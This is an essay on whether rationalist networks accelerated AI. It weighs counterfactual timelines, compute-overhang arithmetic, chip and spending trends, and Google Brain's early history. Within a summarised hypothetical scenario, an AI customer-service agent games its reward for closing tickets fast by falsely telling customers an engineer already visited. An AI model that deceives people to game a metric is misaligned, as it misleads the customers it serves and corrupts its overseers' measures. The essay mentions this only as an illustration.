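People who accuse rationalists of speeding up AI disagree about how much they did so. Émile Torres, the philosopher and historian who wrote the Salon article, thinks it plausible that without the "doomers" there would probably be no race to AGI at all. One commenter on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* suspects that many of the biggest advances would not have happened, and that machine learning engineers would still be optimising for clicks. Another commenter is angry about a speed-up of around five years.

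When someone else in the same discussion asked whether Habryka's "quite large" effect meant more than a decade, the person replying put the chance of that at about 3%, reasoning that unless chips stopped improving, today's experiments would become cheap enough within ten years that somebody would try them. The same person did not regard AGI's early arrival as especially overdetermined.

That reply uses part of the compute-limited model to limit how far belief could have brought frontier AI forward. Belief affects who goes first and how early, but each fall in the price of computing means the next person needs less of it. An experiment that takes ten thousand chips and a determined executive in one decade may take only a curious team with a spare budget in the next. In Torres's version the race might never have started, but I find no mechanism there that would have kept every rich company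 away from language models once they were cheap to train.

These commentators are not neutral either. Habryka had spent almost a decade building the community whose influence he was judging, and Torres wants governments to stop listening to it. Landau-Taylor doesn't share the fear of AGI, because he sees no good reason to think it is near, but a LessWrong commenter notes that he has long moved in the wider rationalist community. Insiders and critics can both overrate a movement's importance, because they know its role far better than they know what other companies' research groups were doing.

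Torres suggests that many of the founders started or joined AGI labs because they thought someone would build AGI eventually, so it might as well be them. If they were right, their labs affected who would build it first more than when it would be built. But if few others would have tried, the founders started a race they thought was already under way.

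## The case that they changed the start and the character of the labs more than the end date

Even if the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI started a race that nobody else was about to start, a third group of writers doubts that it will finish much sooner as a result. They accept that rationalist networks got people working on large, general AI systems early. But they think that a world that began later would have started with better hardware, moved faster, and reached the most powerful systems at nearly the same date. They expect that the labs would have differed more, both in who ran them and in whether anyone there was worried.

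### A history without the warnings

David Manheim, an AI risk researcher, tells such a history in *The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline*, posted on LessWrong in October 2025. He removes a lot at once. In his scenario, Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Altman or Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind. Neither Hinton nor Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, ever becomes worried. Nobody takes AGI seriously outside science fiction, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist.

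In this scenario, AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, still appears, but companies start buying graphics chips in bulk years later than they really did. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese labs do most of the research, and the transformer still comes out of work on translation. By 2021, cloud companies are quietly selling language models between GPT-2 and GPT-3 in ability. The companies call these models "Language Parroting Systems" and do little to make them safe, because they regard misuse as the customer's problem.

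By 2023 the models are hardly any bigger, but far more businesses use them. Researchers at the big firms also publish smaller models for anyone to download. Hobbyists discover that much larger models work much better, but they can't afford to scale up very far.

In this world, the first accidents come in 2025. A telecoms company rewards its customer-service agent for closing tickets quickly, and the agent learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited and found nothing wrong. Companies respond to these failures with monitoring dashboards. At this point, the largest training runs have only just reached the compute of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Then the big firms notice that scaling works and pay for it out of their own profits. By early 2027 they are using GPT-6-level models internally, while outsiders think progress has plateaued. By 2028 this world has mostly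 caught up with *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 forecast in which AI takes over AI research within a few years.

Manheim says that this is a story, not evidence. He offers it as a caution against a story he considers just as fictitious, in which removing the rationalists gives everyone more time. He concludes that someone would eventually have noticed that scaling works, and that a later discovery would by default have meant faster progress with far less attention to safety.

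The ending depends partly on an assumption that has little to do with rationalists. In the story, ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, licenses its technology to several other firms around the time of the pandemic, so chip production can expand quickly once AI companies want more. If ASML had kept its monopoly, as it did in our world, the companies in Manheim's story might have had the money to catch up but not enough chips to buy.

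### How a late start could catch up

The general argument is older than Manheim's story. In 2023 Sam Altman used it to explain why OpenAI was in a hurry. He wrote that many at the company thought the safest path to AGI combined an early arrival with a slow *takeoff*, the transition from the first AGI to much more powerful successors. One reason was that an early arrival would leave "less of a compute overhang". The LessWrong post *Steelmanning OpenAI's short timelines slow takeoff goal* suggests how a later arrival could go. If Google's researchers had published the transformer in 2032, on the hardware of the 2030s, the world might have had GPT-8 by 2035.

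This example compares two worlds, using made-up but fairly realistic numbers. In both, the computing a dollar buys doubles every two years. The first large training run costs $10 million, and spending on the largest run then grows tenfold every two years until it reaches $10 billion, the most anyone will pay. The only difference is that the first run happens in year 0 in the early world and year 5 in the late world. One unit of compute is what $10 million buys in year 0.

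| Year | Early world: cost of largest run | Early world: compute | Late world: cost of largest run | Late world: compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | 1 | none | none |
| 5 | $3.2 billion | 1,800 | $10 million | 5.7 |
| 7 | $10 billion | 11,300 | $100 million | 113 |
| 9 | $10 billion | 22,600 | $1 billion | 2,260 |
| 11 | $10 billion | 45,300 | $10 billion | 45,300 |

In year 5 the early world's largest run is more than 300 times the size of the late world's, but in year 11 the two are equal. If powerful AI takes 50,000 units, both worlds get it on the same day, soon after year 11, so the five-year head start doesn't change the end date. It does give people in the early world eleven years to get used to the technology instead of six.

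Suppose instead that powerful AI takes only 2,000 units. The early world then has it soon after year 5, and the late world just before year 9, so cheaper chips have made up only a little more than one year of the five-year delay. The gap closes completely in the first case because the early world has hit its spending limit and has to wait for chips to improve, which gives the late world time to catch up. So the argument also requires either that powerful AI lie beyond what the leaders can afford for some time, or that the late starters increase their spending faster than the leaders did.

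The real leading labs don't seem to have hit a limit yet. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (November 2026 update) estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023 and that the cost of frontier training runs is growing 3.5 times a year. At those rates, a world that started five years late and followed the same path would still be most of five years behind today.

It might not follow the same path, though. Manheim's late starters are among the richest companies in the world and already make money from smaller models, so they could perhaps raise their spending much faster than OpenAI, which had to persuade donors and then Microsoft. If spending in the example's late world rose from $10 million to $10 billion in two years, it would catch up in year 7. That seems possible for Google or Microsoft, but only after something had convinced their executives that a thousandfold increase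 was worth it.

### Whether the missing work can wait

Like chips, AI methods improve with time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a LessWrong post revised in 2026, collects three estimates of how fast better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance, all roughly a factor of three a year. Over five years, that is a factor of 3^5, or 243, compared with 5.7 from cheaper chips in the example. A late starter can therefore catch up very quickly if others have already found those methods, but otherwise it gets only the much smaller gain from chips.

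Some methods, such as the transformer, would probably already be available, because Google and academics would have gone on publishing. Labs mostly learn others, such as how to keep a training run stable across thousands of chips, by doing large training runs. Zach Stein-Perlman likewise argues in *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) that a lab does better at a run of 10^28 operations if it did one of 10^27 the year before. He describes two simplified models of what happens when a lab stops scaling up and later resumes. In one, the lab immediately catches up to where it would have been without the pause. In the other, it continues at its old speed and stays behind by the length of the pause. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't know where.

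If progress is limited by ideas, and each idea can come only from working with the previous system, the second model is closer to the truth and most of a head start survives. AI that helps with AI research has a similar effect. A commenter on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a LessWrong post that reconstructs OpenAI's reasoning, points out that researchers in the world with the earlier start get useful coding assistants sooner and can use them to speed up their work. The commenter roughly guesses that waiting six months at the start delays the end by about three months, which would mean that half of any head start survives.

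The example also assumes the same chip prices in both worlds, although spending on AI helps to improve chips. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* extends this point to everything a lab needs. Without big labs, hardware companies invest less in research and new factories, fewer people build software for large training runs, and fewer students enter the field. A lab that starts late therefore has less to build on than the example assumes.

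One reader of that post argued that after a three-year pause, a dollar would buy 64 times as much computing, better algorithms would multiply this by another 64, and richer investors would spend eight times as much, so the next training run would be effectively about 32,000 times larger. The first figure is much too high. Epoch AI's rate gives a factor of about 3.3 over three years, and it finds that Nvidia's recent GB300 is only about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100, launched in 2016. The same reader later made a better point, that video games originally paid for Nvidia's chips and that AI labs are not its only customers. This is fairly convincing for the years before 2020, when gamers and others would have kept the chips improving, but less so for the 2020s, so a world that started in 2025 might have chips much like those of our own 2022.

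Other technologies offer little support for rapid catch-up. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) reviews several hundred graphs of technical progress and finds no good example of a technology that was paused by an outside event while its main input kept improving, then shot back up to its old trend. The nearest was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939 because of the war. Engineers meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and when drivers put them in cars in 1963, the record rose very fast for two years without quite returning to the old trend.

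This evidence is weaker against Manheim than it looks. Two of AI Impacts' explanations, that governments rarely lift bans completely and that a ban ends investors' enthusiasm, apply to government-imposed pauses. In Manheim's scenario, nothing is banned and people just haven't noticed an opportunity. The land speed record even resembles his scenario, since the engine had been improving for other customers for years before anyone tried it in a car. A reader also replied to AI Impacts that progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may depend mainly on compute, which gets cheaper anyway. But that reply assumes the compute-limited model, and much of the dispute is about whether that model is right.

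### Does the quiet world need so many changes?

Some of Manheim's readers objected more to the beginning of the story than to its end. One thought that a world without Yudkowsky and Bostrom would look much more like ours by 2025, with different people and companies in the lead and progress perhaps a year behind at most. The same reader argued that as neural networks improved, people would still have wanted to beat humans at Go and build better chatbots.

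Manheim replied that people who argue this way treat technology as predetermined. He asked whether Microsoft and Facebook would have focused on language models, given the goals they had. He also pointed to nuclear power and to solar power, which companies largely abandoned for a couple of decades when the excitement went away. He argued that founders matter a great deal, because the AI companies whose founders worried about safety still differ tremendously from those whose founders did not.

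His solar and nuclear examples support the slow start he describes better than the fast catch-up. They show that a technology can stagnate when few people are excited about it, but neither industry quickly returned to its old trend afterwards. If language models had stagnated similarly, the delay could have lasted well past 2028.

Manheim and his critic disagree less about the character of the labs. Both expect that without the rationalist community, the labs would have paid less attention to the possibility of doom and done less work on *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Another reader suggested that concern about safety might have arisen another way, if companion chatbots had driven some users to suicide and politicians had begun asking what values the models had. Manheim doubted that this would lead to the same kind of research, because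 engineers who think of a model as a clever parrot will treat a bad answer as an error to patch. He noted that many smart people still see models that way after years of hearing the arguments.

Ordinary commercial pressure would plausibly have produced some safety work, because a company loses money when its agent lies to customers. It would probably have produced much less research on dangers that had not yet harmed anyone. *evalu's Shortform* goes further and credits Yudkowsky and other early figures with drawing AI safety towards careful thinking, when it might have attracted clever people into whatever was popular. Another LessWrong user replied that members of many subcultures see themselves as especially virtuous in this way, which is a good reason to discount the claim somewhat.

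### The same date, but better or worse?

People can agree on both dates and still disagree about whether the early start did good. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* gives the case that it did, although its two authors don't fully accept it. Researchers can experiment on powerful systems only once those systems exist, governments usually regulate in response to what they can see, and the public needs practice with AI. A year with strong but not overwhelming AI in use may therefore be worth more than a year before such AI exists. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* likewise argues that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening and to put regulation in place.

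Yudkowsky himself rejects this argument. He and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, respond to it in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website for their book about the danger of superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect intelligence to have thresholds, so a gradual increase in computing could still lead to a sudden change in what AI can do. They also think alignment takes a long series of steps, each depending on the last, and that releasing ever smarter models as fast as possible does not get people through those steps. They add that Altman gave the overhang as a reason to hurry and then rushed to build far more computing hardware, which makes an overhang larger. This is a fair reason to doubt Altman's sincerity, but it isn't evidence about whether a late start would have caught up.

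People who think safety researchers learn most from powerful models will welcome the extra years of chatbots, even if the early labs brought the end date slightly closer. But talented people spent those years building larger models instead of working out how to control them, so someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares could regret them even if the end date had not moved.

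## Chips, data and commercial demand after 2012

Labs that started later could catch up only if chips, data and methods kept improving while nobody was trying to build AGI. Until 2012 they did improve this way. Gamers paid for the chips, an academic who wanted computers to recognise objects collected the data, and the researchers who combined the two wanted computers to read handwriting and label photographs. The years after 2012 are harder to judge because a growing share of the money came from people who specifically wanted more AI, some of whom had rationalist ties.

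### From video games to neural networks

A graphics processing unit (GPU) calculates the colours of millions of pixels many times a second. Each pixel needs only a little arithmetic, mostly independent of its neighbours, so a GPU has hundreds of small processors working in parallel, whereas an ordinary processor (CPU) has a few fast ones. Training a neural network also mainly takes vast numbers of small multiplications and additions, so chips designed for games happen to be good at it.

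GPUs were at first awkward to use for neural networks. Until 2007, programmers had to translate their problem into a series of graphics operations (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010, *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*). A few researchers, including a group at Microsoft, did this for small neural networks from 2005 and got modest speed-ups. In 2007 Nvidia, which made most of its money from gamers, released CUDA, a system for programming its GPUs in a language much like C.

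Two years later, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, used CUDA to train networks on a GTX 280, a gaming card. Similar published networks had 1.6 to 3.8 million parameters, and the researchers wanted to train networks with 100 million. For large networks, the card was up to 70 times as fast as a two-core CPU, which cut training time from several weeks to about a day. They thought that just using more parameters or more data might greatly improve results. Andrew Ng later co-founded Google Brain and ran Baidu's AI research. He has compared worrying about evil superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, so it is hard to credit the rationalists with his enthusiasm for scale.

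Cireşan's group in Switzerland, which included Schmidhuber, used the same model of card to test whether neural networks needed the refinements researchers had added over the years. They trained a plain network with 12 million parameters by back-propagation, the standard way of adjusting parameters, which they called "ancient". After about 115 hours of training, it misread 35 of the 10,000 handwritten digits in a standard test, compared with 39 for the best earlier method. They concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms. The next year, in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), the group combined several such networks and beat every published method. It also won a 2011 contest in recognising traffic signs, with fewer errors than human volunteers.

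ImageNet was a broader test than digits or traffic signs. It is a collection of photographs that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began in 2007. Li's team took pictures from the web and paid tens of thousands of online workers to label them, and the collection grew to about 15 million images in 22,000 categories. Starting in 2010, a yearly contest used a subset with 1.2 million training images and 1,000 categories. A program made five guesses per image and was wrong if none matched the label.

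*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the network now known as AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition. It had 60 million parameters and took five to six days to train on two GTX 580s, gaming cards that cost roughly $500 each. The winning entry averaged several versions of the network, though a single version would also have won easily. The entry's error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which didn't use a deep network.

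Without AlexNet, another group would probably have produced a similar result within a year or two. Groups in California, Switzerland and Toronto had all begun training large networks on gaming cards within five years of CUDA's release, and the Swiss group was already winning contests. None of them needed to hear about superintelligence to start this work. ImageNet looks harder to replace than AlexNet, since Fei-Fei Li has recalled that colleagues advised against the project and funders turned it down. But Li, like the GPU engineers, had no connection to LessWrong.

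### The auction for Hinton's company

After the contest, Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever formed a company called DNNresearch, which had no products and no plans to make any. According to the journalist Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021), they sold it that December, during a conference at Lake Tahoe, in an auction that Hinton ran by email between Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind. Each new bid had to raise the price by at least $1 million, and the sale would close if an hour passed without one. DeepMind, a young company that could offer only its own shares, dropped out first, followed by Microsoft. Google and Baidu kept bidding until the price reached $44 million, when Hinton stopped the auction because he preferred to work at Google.

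The large bidders already knew what they wanted deep learning for. In October 2012, Microsoft's head of research gave a talk in Tianjin while software transcribed his English, translated it into Chinese and spoke the translation. Google had moved Android's voice search to neural networks that year, and in 2013 it used a network much like AlexNet to let people search their own unlabelled photos for things like "sunset". Baidu used neural networks to predict which advertisements people would click on. Machine translation moved to neural networks in the middle of the decade.

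Google's engineers calculated in 2013 that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the speech recognition neural networks would double the computing its data centres had to do. The company therefore designed its own AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and had it running by 2015. Google's reasons for this large investment in AI hardware had nothing to do with AGI.

Companies also competed for the few people who knew how to train these networks. Facebook hired LeCun in December 2013, Google bought DeepMind a month later, and Baidu hired Ng in the spring of 2014. That year, Peter Lee of Microsoft Research said that a top deep learning expert cost about as much as a promising professional quarterback.

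So deep learning would have had rich backers even without the rationalist community. Three of the four bidders had no rationalist ties, and the one that did could not afford to win. But the backers were paying for better speech and image recognition and better ad ranking. A company can get very good at these tasks with networks much smaller than GPT-3, and can train such networks for years without finding a reason to build one large general model. The auction is therefore good evidence that the talent and chips would have been available, but weaker evidence about how anyone would have used them.

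### Who made the curves go up

People who think frontier AI was inevitable often point to how smoothly its inputs have grown. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated the cost of training, including chips, energy and staff. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) measured how fast better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. The table adds the figures Epoch AI gave in November 2026.

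| Quantity | Period | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, milestone systems | before 2010 | doubled about every 20 months | Sevilla and colleagues |
| Training compute, milestone systems | 2010–2022 | doubled about every 6 months | Sevilla and colleagues |
| Training compute, frontier language models | since 2020 | 5 times a year | Epoch AI |
| Cost of the largest training runs | since 2016 | 2.4 times a year | Cottier and colleagues |
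| Chip performance per dollar | since 2023 | 1.49 times a year | Epoch AI |
| Compute needed for a given language-modelling result | 2012–2023 | halved about every 8 months | Ho and colleagues |

Before 2010, training compute grew at about the pace of Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. Researchers had normal budgets, which bought more compute each year. Since 2010, compute has grown much faster than chips have improved, mostly because developers have spent more. If spending on a training run grows by a factor of 3.5 a year, which is Epoch AI's latest estimate, and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute as the year before, compute grows by a factor of 5.2. Spending accounts for more than three-quarters of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI also found that each year since 2018, developers of leading models used 1.69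 times as many chips and ran them for 1.53 times as long, while the chips became only 1.41 times as fast.

This weakens the argument from smooth curves. AI researchers had little influence over the price of a gaming card in 2012, but people at OpenAI chose the size of the largest training run in 2020. We therefore can't use a trend that includes OpenAI's own models to show that OpenAI's existence didn't matter.

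Sevilla and colleagues found a separate group of AI systems trained with 10 to 100 times as much compute as their contemporaries. The group began in late 2015 with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. DeepMind had rationalist ties, but by then Google owned it and paid for its computers.

However, training compute also grew quickly at places without such ties. Compute for the smaller systems in the same data kept doubling every five or six months, with no visible change when much larger systems appeared. In 2024, Epoch AI found that the compute behind Meta's top models had grown about 7 times a year since 2015, a little faster than at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, although the ranges of uncertainty overlap. Meta started from a lower base, and some of that growth came after GPT-3. Still, these figures make it unlikely that only people worried about superintelligence wanted more compute.

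Language models started far behind the largest AI systems in compute. From the transformer's publication in June 2017 until 2024, the compute used for notable language models grew more than ninefold a year, though much of this growth was catching up. The largest language models reached the scale of the largest AI systems of any kind only around mid-2020, near the launch of GPT-3, and then grew about fivefold a year. Epoch AI suggests that there may have been a compute overhang between 2010 and 2018, but is not confident of this.

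Comparing GPT-3 with AlphaGo Zero, a later version of the Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, makes the overhang easier to believe. An analysis that Sevilla and colleagues cite found that GPT-3 took only about one and a half times as much training compute. So a single company had already used nearly enough compute to train GPT-3 three years early. This doesn't quite mean that anyone could have trained GPT-3 in 2017. Most of AlphaGo Zero's compute went on practice games, which many machines can play separately, whereas the chips training a large language model have to exchange results constantly. The transformer was also only a few months old.

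### Whether better methods need bigger computers

Ho and colleagues analyzed more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023, each scored on how well it predicted the next word in standard collections of text. They fitted a formula in which error falls with larger models, more data and each later year, and used the effect of the year to measure improvements in methods. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score halved roughly every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Over nine years, this would make methods about 22,000 times as efficient. They attribute 60–95% of the improvement in performance to larger models and more data, and the rest to better methods.

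They warned that the gains might depend on scale, and Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed improvements from a small modern transformer one at a time and measured how much extra compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. They also replaced the transformer with an LSTM, a type of network that Schmidhuber co-invented. Multiplying the individual gains over the LSTM gives a factor of 21.7, but the changes together reduced compute by a factor of only 7.9. Even allowing generously for factors they didn't test, such as better data, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain in small models.

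Much of the missing gain seems to appear only in large training runs. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. If the gap keeps widening at the same rate, it reaches a factor of several hundred at the scale of 2023 training runs. The better balance between model size and data that DeepMind published in 2022 also helps more in larger runs. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. Their largest networks had only 29 million parameters, so most of this is extrapolation.

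If they are right, a late starter has less to discover than it seems. Anyone who had the transformer could have got most of the efficiency gain by training a bigger one, which helps Manheim's late starters catch up. But a researcher with a modest computer would have had less reason to get excited. Gundlach and colleagues point out that methods like this can look unremarkable in small tests, so people may not recognise them until someone has paid for a large one. Without an eager lab, researchers might have had the right design for years without knowing how good it was.

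*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another reading. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because that was where they were looking. If budgets had stayed small, the same people might have found methods that suit small budgets. This seems plausible for the many minor refinements, but less so for the transformer, which Google's researchers designed before anyone was training language models on thousands of chips.

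### Why the ingredients do not set a date

In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google Brain, argued that an idea can succeed because it suits the hardware and software of its time, whether or not it is the best idea available. Her main example is neural networks. LeCun had combined back-propagation with a network of AlexNet's general type by 1989, but CPUs suited other approaches better, and most of the field gave up on neural networks for two decades. The games industry later developed GPUs, which happened to suit neural networks.

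Even the companies that stood to gain most from GPUs were slow to see their value. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Ranzato, Monga and colleagues, 2012) describes a billion-connection network that Google trained for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores. The following year, in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, researchers at Stanford and Nvidia trained networks of that size in a couple of days on three machines with GPUs. Ng worked on both projects and had shown in 2009 that a gaming card could train neural networks.

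Hooker's argument counts against the idea that earlier technology determines exactly when later technology arrives. If games had needed a different kind of arithmetic, deep learning might have arrived years later. A rich company could still have used CPUs, as Google did, so the delay would have depended on how much it was willing to spend. But the role of luck in hardware doesn't show that rationalists mattered, because chance can make history unpredictable without giving any particular group much influence over it.

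The gaps between when an ingredient became available and when it was used are more informative. AlexNet came five years after CUDA, although the use was fairly obvious and several groups were trying. GPT-3 came about three years after the transformer and AlphaGo Zero. With gaps this long, an eager lab could have changed a date by a few years, but the gaps don't show whether one did. The same is true of the two-year gap that Barnett and colleagues cite for GPT-4.

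By 2020 the large companies had enough money to train a model like GPT-3. A LessWrong post from that year, *Are we in an AI overhang?*, put the compute for GPT-3 at about $5 million, when Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development. The post estimated that the chips came to about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales. Nvidia reported $1.14 billion in such sales for that spring, so the true share was probably under 0.5%. Dozens of companies could have bought the ingredients for GPT-3 at that price, so if anything held them back, it was the lack of a reason to do so.

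### When AI began to pay for its own chips

Manheim's account and the compute-limited model both assume that better chips come from outside the AI field. Nvidia's annual reports show roughly when that stopped being true. Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so each year in this table mostly covers the previous calendar year.

| Financial year | Gaming revenue | Data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|
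| 2016 | $2.8 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 2018 | $5.5 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 2020 | $5.5 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 2022 | $12.5 billion | $10.6 billion |
| 2023 | $9.1 billion | $15.0 billion |
| 2024 | $10.4 billion | $47.5 billion |
| 2025 | $11.4 billion | $115.2 billion |

When OpenAI started in December 2015, Nvidia was earning about eight times as much revenue from gaming as from data centres. Data-centre revenue overtook gaming revenue for good in the 2023 financial year, which had only two months left when ChatGPT came out, and more than tripled the next year. These figures show the broad pattern but don't measure AI demand exactly, because cryptocurrency miners bought some of the gaming cards and data centres use Nvidia's products for more than AI.

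The demand that made AI chips a major business in their own right came before the chatbot boom. Much of it came from cloud companies, which bought GPUs to rent out and to run search, advertising and recommendations. Nvidia added special circuits for neural networks to its V100 chip in 2017, and it announced the H100, the chip that powered the boom, eight months before ChatGPT. A world without rationalist networks would very likely have had both chips, perhaps a little later.

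We can't assume this after 2022, because companies have since spent more on AI than they would to improve products such as photo search. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023, following ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5 times a year since. Its sales estimates add up to about $4 billion of spending on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in constant dollars. By June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash coming in from their operations within months.

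At first, the boom increased the number of chips more than it improved their performance per dollar, which rose only about 6% a year between early 2023 and mid-2024, when demand was growing fastest, according to Epoch AI. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Designing a chip takes several years, so Nvidia had probably begun work on Blackwell, too, before ChatGPT was released.

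If so, a company starting late, around 2025, might have found chips nearly as good as ours but far fewer of them, and it could not have fixed this quickly by placing a large order. In Manheim's story, ASML avoids the shortage by licensing its chip-printing machines to other firms. But Epoch AI found that the bottlenecks in making AI chips in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins memory and processors together, rather than the supply of the processors that ASML's machines help to print. Manufacturers expanded memory and packaging capacity because AI companies were already queuing for it. If that demand had come later, the expansion presumably would have too.

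## Google Brain from 2011 to the transformer and after

Google applied chips, data and money to neural networks earlier and on a larger scale than almost anyone else, and the people who led this work did not get the idea from rationalists. Its research team Google Brain, which started in 2011, invented the transformer and several of the methods that led to it. Google Brain is therefore the best evidence of how far a lab could get without rationalist networks, and perhaps also of where such a lab would have stopped.

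### One learning algorithm

In early 2011, the Google engineer Jeff Dean ran into Andrew Ng in one of the company's kitchens. Dean had built much of the software behind Google's search engine. Ng, who taught at Stanford and consulted for Google, told him about Project Marvin, a small neural network effort he had recently helped start. Lewis-Kraus (2016) writes in *The Great A.I. Awakening* that Dean began working on it in the fifth of his time that Google set aside for side projects, and suggested bringing in Greg Corrado, a colleague with a background in neuroscience. Engineers were soon calling the project Google Brain.

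Ng wanted to do more than improve products. *The Man Behind the Google Brain* (Hernandez, 2013) reports that around 2006 he came across a theory that human intelligence stems from a single algorithm. Experiments had suggested that, very early in development, the part of the brain that normally processes sound could learn to process sight instead. If the same tissue can learn either task, a single program might be able to as well, without separate software for each sense. Ng said the theory made progress seem possible on "a small part of the AI dream within our lifetime".

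A researcher who regards fear of superintelligence as silly had reached the idea of a general learning machine through neuroscience. But "a small part" within a lifetime is a modest hope. It is a good reason to do research, and a much weaker reason to bet a company on building AGI soon.

Dean's interest was older and more practical. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, Dean described writing an undergraduate thesis in 1990 on training neural networks with 32 processors at once. Dean had hoped that 32 would be enough, but now thinks the method needed about a million times more computing power to work on real problems. Dean and Ng (2012) explained the project to the public in *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I*, mostly by discussing bad transcriptions, bad translations and the labour of labelling pictures by hand. They also noted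 that an adult human brain has around 100 trillion connections, which left their networks plenty of room to grow.

### The cat experiment

Google's data centres had no GPUs at the time, so the team first had to find a way to train one network on many ordinary computers. Dean's thesis had compared two ways to do this. In *data parallelism*, every machine has a copy of the whole network and learns from different examples. The machines then combine their adjustments. In *model parallelism*, each machine holds a different piece of the network. The Brain team built software that did both.

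The team used it for the experiment that made Google Brain famous. Quoc Le, a student of Ng's and the project's first intern, led the training of the billion-connection network, which ran on 16,000 CPU cores. Most networks at the time had between one and ten million connections. The researchers showed it 10 million unlabeled still images from YouTube. The network had to compress each image and then reconstruct it, which it could do well only by picking up patterns that recur across many images. One of its artificial neurons came to respond strongly to cats' faces, and another responded to human faces.

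The researchers then trained the network further on labelled ImageNet pictures in about 20,000 categories. It correctly identified 15.8% of new pictures, compared with 9.3% for the best earlier system. A few months later, AlexNet succeeded with labelled pictures and two gaming cards, which made 16,000 cores seem excessive. But Dean drew a lasting conclusion from the cat experiment. He told Patel that it supported his sense that scaling up neural networks was a good idea, so Google should keep pushing. He reached this conclusion in 2012, three years before OpenAI existed, so Google didn't need rationalists to bring it the belief that bigger networks work better, whether or not they promoted that belief elsewhere.

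Google's speech team soon replaced part of its system with a neural network, which brought the largest improvement in quality anyone had seen in 20 years. The head of Google X, the division that first housed Brain, said the project had covered the whole division's costs.

### From translation to language models

Google used language models long before it had neural ones. Noam Shazeer, who joined in 2000 and later co-invented the transformer, built a spelling corrector that could correct "scrumbled uggs Bundict" to "scrambled eggs Benedict". In 2007 the translation team used a model that counted how often each sequence of five words occurred in two trillion words of text. It won a government-run contest but took 12 hours to translate a sentence, until Dean cut this to about a tenth of a second by keeping the counts in memory. Shazeer says counting word sequences never felt like a route to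 artificial intelligence.

Neural networks were harder to apply to translation than to pictures, because sentences vary in length and word order matters. In September 2014, Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Le published *sequence-to-sequence learning*, which used two networks. One read the source sentence word by word and compressed it into a fixed-length list of numbers, and the other wrote the translation from that list. Academics in Canada and Germany published two closely related papers within about a week, a good example of multiple discovery. One of those papers also introduced *attention*, which let the second network use all the source words instead of relying on one compressed summary. Hinton told Lewis-Kraus that he had expected this work to take at least five more years.

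Turning the method into a product took two years. Le's system struggled with sentences of more than about seven words, and engineers needed two months to reproduce its results in Google's newer software. In February 2016 Dean and Corrado proposed to the head of Google Translate that they replace his whole system. He cautiously guessed that it would take three years. Dean thought they could do it by the end of the year, and they did it in nine months. The new system improved translation overnight by about as much as the old one had in its lifetime. Mike Schuster, who led the engineering, believed that someone else would do it if Google didn't, and Baidu had already published work on neural translation.

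Google could afford to run such a system because it had its own chip, the TPU, which was deliberately less precise than an ordinary processor. Instead of multiplying 12.246 by 54.392, it would in effect multiply 12 by 54. Neural networks still work with this sort of rounding, and less precise multipliers are smaller, so the designers could fit many more of them on a chip. The first TPU could only run networks that Google had already trained, but the 2017 version could also train them.

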